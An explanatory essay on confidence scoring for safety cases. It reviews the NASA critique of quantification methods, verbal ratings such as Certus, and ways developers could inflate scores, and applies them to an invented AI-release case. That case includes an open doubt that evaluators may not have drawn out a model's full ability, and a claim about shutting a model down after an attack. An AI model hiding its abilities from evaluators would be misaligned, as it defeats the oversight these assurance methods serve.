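A threshold is meaningful only in terms of the cases it accepts and rejects, and those depend on the rule. A company can't convert a threshold from one rule to another by rescaling it. Under DF-QuAD, a threshold of 0.945 accepts the claim with the single strong test and rejects the claim with three middling ones. Quadratic energy scores the first claim 0.72 and the second 0.85, so any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second.

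The settings within a rule matter as much as the choice of rule. Changing the base from e to 2, or the value for h3 from 0.5 to 0.8, shifts the scores but not the threshold. A company would have to fix the rule and all its settings, score a set of cases on which experienced reviewers already agree, and then set the threshold where it separates the good cases from the bad ones. It would have to repeat this after any change to the rule.

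*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA review by Graydon and Holloway, found that few of the proposals specified exactly how to use their results to make a decision. Without a decision rule, readers cannot tell whether 80% confidence is enough for release.

### How the NASA review tested the methods

Graydon and Holloway gathered all the proposals they could find, which came to 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they noted the inventors' claims and evidence. If there was a worked example, they tried to reproduce it to check that they had understood the method. They then altered the example to look for an implausible result, keeping the inventors' weights and rules where possible so that nobody could blame the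 result on misuse.

They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. They could not test the other three, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third had an example that gave them nothing plausible to vary.

The clearest failure concerns a method based on belief functions, which rates how sufficient and how insufficient the evidence for a claim is and treats the rest as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway took an example argument that engineers have dealt with all of a system's identified hazards and enlarged it to 21 hazards.

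| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, no evidence undermined | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence for one hazard turns out to be very poor | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history counts strongly against safety | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard, with 19 others merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the first three versions and rejects the fourth. In the second and third, good evidence elsewhere hides a serious problem. Six of the 12 techniques hid missing or contrary evidence in this way. The fourth version describes the same system as the second, with the same evidence, and differs only in how the analysts divided the hazards. Three techniques had this weakness, where dividing the hazards differently can change the result. In every published example of an argument over hazards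 that included weights, the inventors weighted the hazards equally, and their papers gave no other guidance on choosing weights.

Other failures were specific to one technique. One method scored trust in a hazard log using questions such as whether the person who checked the log was independent of the person who wrote it, and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the top score, because the method checked only whether that information existed. Another method modelled the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it gave identical results for a system whose worst failure is extremely rare and one whose worst failure is also its most frequent, although the expected harm differs by a factor of at least 100,000.

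The inventors had little evidence that their scores are accurate. One team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the experts could have known this, and note that survey respondents tend to give the answer they think the researchers want. Other inventors relied on the mathematical properties of the underlying theory. Very different rules can satisfy the same properties, as with the principles for gradual semantics, so having those properties does not show that a method's scores are accurate.

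The review proposes three tests that a technique would have to pass:

- People who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not enough, since a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores.
- Higher scores should go with fewer accidents and incidents.

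The last test is the most important and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and companies keep most safety arguments confidential.

### Replies to the review

A method that fails in odd cases may still work well in ordinary ones, but according to the review, showing this would take studies of typical analysts working on typical arguments. Supporters could also argue that companies need some measure of confidence and have nothing better. Graydon and Holloway answer that a number no more accurate than a word could be riskier than the word, because readers trust precise figures more than they should.

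Bloomfield and Rushby accept that methods that treat a probability as the whole assessment have serious problems. They calculate probabilities only for cases that have already passed a logical check, allow only five kinds of argument step, and use cautious formulas. They believe this avoids the failures in the review, but say they still need to confirm it. The reply is convincing for hidden evidence, because reviewers would send back an argument with one very poor piece of evidence before anyone calculated a score. It is weaker for the division of hazards, because two divisions of the same hazards can both pass the logical check and still get different products.

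They also concede that assessors may disagree widely about how much confidence a piece of evidence deserves, which makes the inputs to the calculation unreliable. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the cyber template and expect that confidence in a completed version of that case could easily fall to zero. Both groups therefore use the numbers mainly for comparisons.

### Confidence in words

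In a dissertation at the University of Victoria, Diemert responds to the review differently, by replacing numerical inputs with words. Diemert's language, Certus, has nine standard levels of belief, each representing a fuzzy set, which is a range of values with gradual boundaries. The rules that carry these levels up the argument can also depend on facts about the case, such as whether a report exists or whether a live safety indicator has reached its danger level.

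In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, the rule for a piece of evidence gives it very high belief once the developers attach a code inspection report. The rule for the claim above it allows code inspection to justify only low belief, however good the inspection was, and the top claim ends up at low. A developer could apply the same idea to an AI model by limiting how much belief in h1 could come from capture-the-flag exercises alone.

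The default values in Certus's software would also suit the invented case. The software treats unrated evidence as uncertain and unrated objections as certain, so D would count in full until someone investigated it, and E2 would add no support until someone reviewed it. Neither the T-norm rule nor dialectical conjunction makes this distinction between support and objections. The software's default for combining several claims is less suitable because it merges them. In one of Diemert's examples, a rejected ground and another with high belief merge into mere scepticism. Since C needs all its premises, an assessor should choose the stricter option, which uses the minimum.

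Diemert tests Certus for properties that a trustworthy method should have. To test stability, he varies an argument's depth and breadth and tracks how belief changes as it moves up the argument. The sensitivity analysis examines how the standard rules respond to changes in their inputs, and the scalability analysis covers large arguments. Size is a problem for such a language. With nine levels, a merging rule written out in full for a claim with five premises has 59,049 cases, so the software calculates the result directly. The stability and sensitivity analyses are close to the review's test on different arguments for the same system. Such tests can expose a method that hides bad evidence or reacts wildly to small changes, but they cannot show that systems rated "high" have fewer accidents than systems rated "low".

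AI developers also use verbal ratings in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For example, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5, meaning the risk that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low". This rating describes the size of the risk, while a strength score for C describes how well the argument supports a claim about that risk. A developer could rate a risk as low on excellent evidence or on almost none, so a reader needs both the rating and the score.

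Verbal ratings avoid false precision but can still be inconsistent. The review describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged argument steps on a five-point verbal scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories. The students' ratings differed from those calculated by Cyra and Górski's method by about as much. The students may not represent professional reviewers, and Cyra and Górski used the same data to set up and test their method. Even so, a company should be wary of a decision that depends on the difference between "low" and "very low".

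Words are also harder to check than numbers. If a developer reports a score of 0.24 with its inputs, a reviewer can recalculate it and see how it changes with h3, but a reviewer who disagrees with "low" can only ask how the developer arrived at it. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining such terms numerically, for example by calling a risk unacceptable if the probability of losses above a stated amount exceeds a stated threshold. Defined this way, "low" would be a claim that a safety case could argue for.

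### One number or several

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think confidence can be reduced to a single measurement. They leave it to people to make the final judgement of whether a case is good enough, weighing the support for the claim, the objections to it and the accepted risks together.

A single score is not enough because it leaves out doubts accepted as risks. A case with no such doubts and a case with 40 can have the same score. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also sort doubts by severity. A finished case cannot contain significant doubts. It can contain minor ones, but a company must watch the total, since ten of the same kind might be acceptable and a hundred might not. Negligible doubts are harmless even in large numbers.

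This sorting works only if someone can estimate the risk. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for the claim that monitoring would catch new kinds of cyberattack within a day, because accepting a doubt about it requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The untested h3 raises the same difficulty, so a developer that calls it a minor doubt is guessing.

The best argument for calculating a number anyway is that it shows where people disagree. Suppose two reviewers both think the case is "promising but incomplete", and both put h1 at 0.9 and h2 at 0.8. One puts h3 at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, so the product rule gives them 0.14 and 0.58. They disagree only about h3, long autonomous operation, and can ask each other why. Barrett and colleagues think that this kind of detailed shared understanding, for instance between developers and regulators, may be the most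 realistic goal. They also found that working out the estimates can improve the safety case, even when the estimates are poor.

A number can also direct effort, though less automatically than it seems. Barrett and colleagues propose a priority score for open doubts. They put doubts that threaten the logic of the argument first, then those that would force major changes to the system. For the rest, they add the probability that the doubt is justified to the gain in confidence from refuting it, and divide by the effort of investigating it. They try this on two doubts about the claim that a company could detect a new attack and shut its model down within a week:

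| Doubt | Probability that it is justified | Gain from refuting it | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks may go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure to stay online may delay shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

All these inputs are invented for illustration. Only the gain comes from the calculated confidence, and it contributes very little to the total. The company can choose a weight for each term, but the weight on effort divides every score by the same amount, so a team short of staff could not use it to change the order. The procedure is still a useful checklist, but most of its guidance comes from the team's judgement about which doubts are likely to be right.

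### Raising a score without new evidence

Once a company ties release to a score, its staff have a reason to raise the score, and rewriting the case takes less work than testing the model. A score could therefore make paper safety more common. This adds to Greenblatt's criticism, reported by Feakins and colleagues, that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence throughout development.

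A reviewer can check for this by rewriting the case in ways that add little or no information and scoring it again. The NASA review's finding about merged hazards suggests one such change, and the earlier sections suggest others. The table applies three such changes to the example, leaving D out. In the first, the developer splits h2 into ten parts and cites E2 for each. In the second, the developer adds ten hacking tests, each with a weight of only 0.1, and the assessor treats them as independent. In the third, the developer deletes h3.

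| Rule | Original | Split h2 | Add weak tests | Delete h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Dialectical conjunction with DF-QuAD | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Equal-weight average, h3 at 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Product rule, h3 at 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Dialectical conjunction, claims weighted 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

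A trustworthy rule would leave the score unchanged when the developer splits h2, raise it only slightly for the weak tests, and not raise it when h3 disappears. No rule in the table meets all three conditions in a useful way. The DF-QuAD score barely changes, but only because it is already close to its maximum and h3 was never in the graph. Splitting h2 and adding weak tests can both inflate the quadratic energy score, because the rule adds up everything that supports C.

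The product rule has the opposite fault. Splitting h2 into ten parts cuts the score from 0.36 to 0.05 if the assessor gives each part a probability of 0.8 and treats the parts as independent. If one test supports all ten parts, they would tend to hold or fail together, and the score should stay close to 0.36. A company that used the rule carelessly would give developers lower scores for breaking hazards down in detail and higher scores for merging them into vague ones.

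The last row resists splitting and weak tests because a premise without evidence keeps C at 0. But C still jumps to 0.72 when the developer deletes h3. No formula can prevent this, since it only works on the premises it receives. The reviewer needs a hazard list that the developer does not control, and should score the case against it. The reviewer can also merge weak tests that may share a flaw, as with E1 and E3.

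It also helps to agree on the criteria for deployment (step 3 in Diemert's method) before rating the objections and the evidence (steps 5 and 6). A company that chooses its rule, settings and threshold before anyone sees the results has fewer chances to adjust them to fit those results.

### What to put beside the score

Executives who decide about release may not be able to check a safety case themselves, so Barrett and colleagues recommend a visual summary with short written explanations. It should cover the quality of the evidence and the argument, how much outside experts agree, and the calculated confidence. In their example for a cyber case, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask why. Prompting that question is a good reason to show the confidence figure, provided the page also explains why it is low.

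Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluator finish with a signed judgement, which they call a sentencing statement. In it, the evaluator states whether the system is adequately safe, or that the case is insufficient to judge. The evaluator also explains whether they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and have looked for doubts and biases. Finally, they name the evidence that could prove the judgement wrong. Unlike a score, the statement makes a named person responsible for the conclusion.

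For the invented case, a page for the board could contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is safe to release, with "safe" defined as a maximum probability of a stated loss |
| Scope | Cyber risk, biological risk and long autonomous operation; no outside review of the hazard list |
| h1, cyber risk | Evaluation E1; probability 0.61 while D is open |
| h2, biological risk | Evaluation E2; probability 0.8 |
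| h3, long autonomous operation | No evidence |
| Open objections | D: the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability; not investigated |
| Accepted risks | None so far; any entry needs a name and reasons |
| Score | 0.24 by the product rule with h3 at 0.5; 0.10 if h3 is 0.2, and 0.39 if it is 0.8 |
| What could change the result | A test of long autonomous operation; the elicitation logs for E1 |
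| Evaluator's judgement | The case is insufficient to support release |

The score comes late in this table so that the reader first sees that h3 has no evidence. The range beside it shows how much the score depends on a value that somebody chose.

Barrett and colleagues advise stating a risk as a 10% chance that something goes wrong rather than a 90% chance that it doesn't, because the positive version tends to make people accept more risk. That advice suits estimates of harm but not confidence in a claim. Turning a score of 0.24 into "a 76% chance that the model is unsafe" would mislead the board, because most of that doubt comes from missing tests rather than signs of danger. "We have not tested long autonomous operation" is clearer than either figure.

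Companies can also test whether such a page works. Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials with the intended readers, run by people who did not design the page. One group of executives could see only the score and another the full table. Both groups could then say whether they would release the model and which hazard lacks a test.
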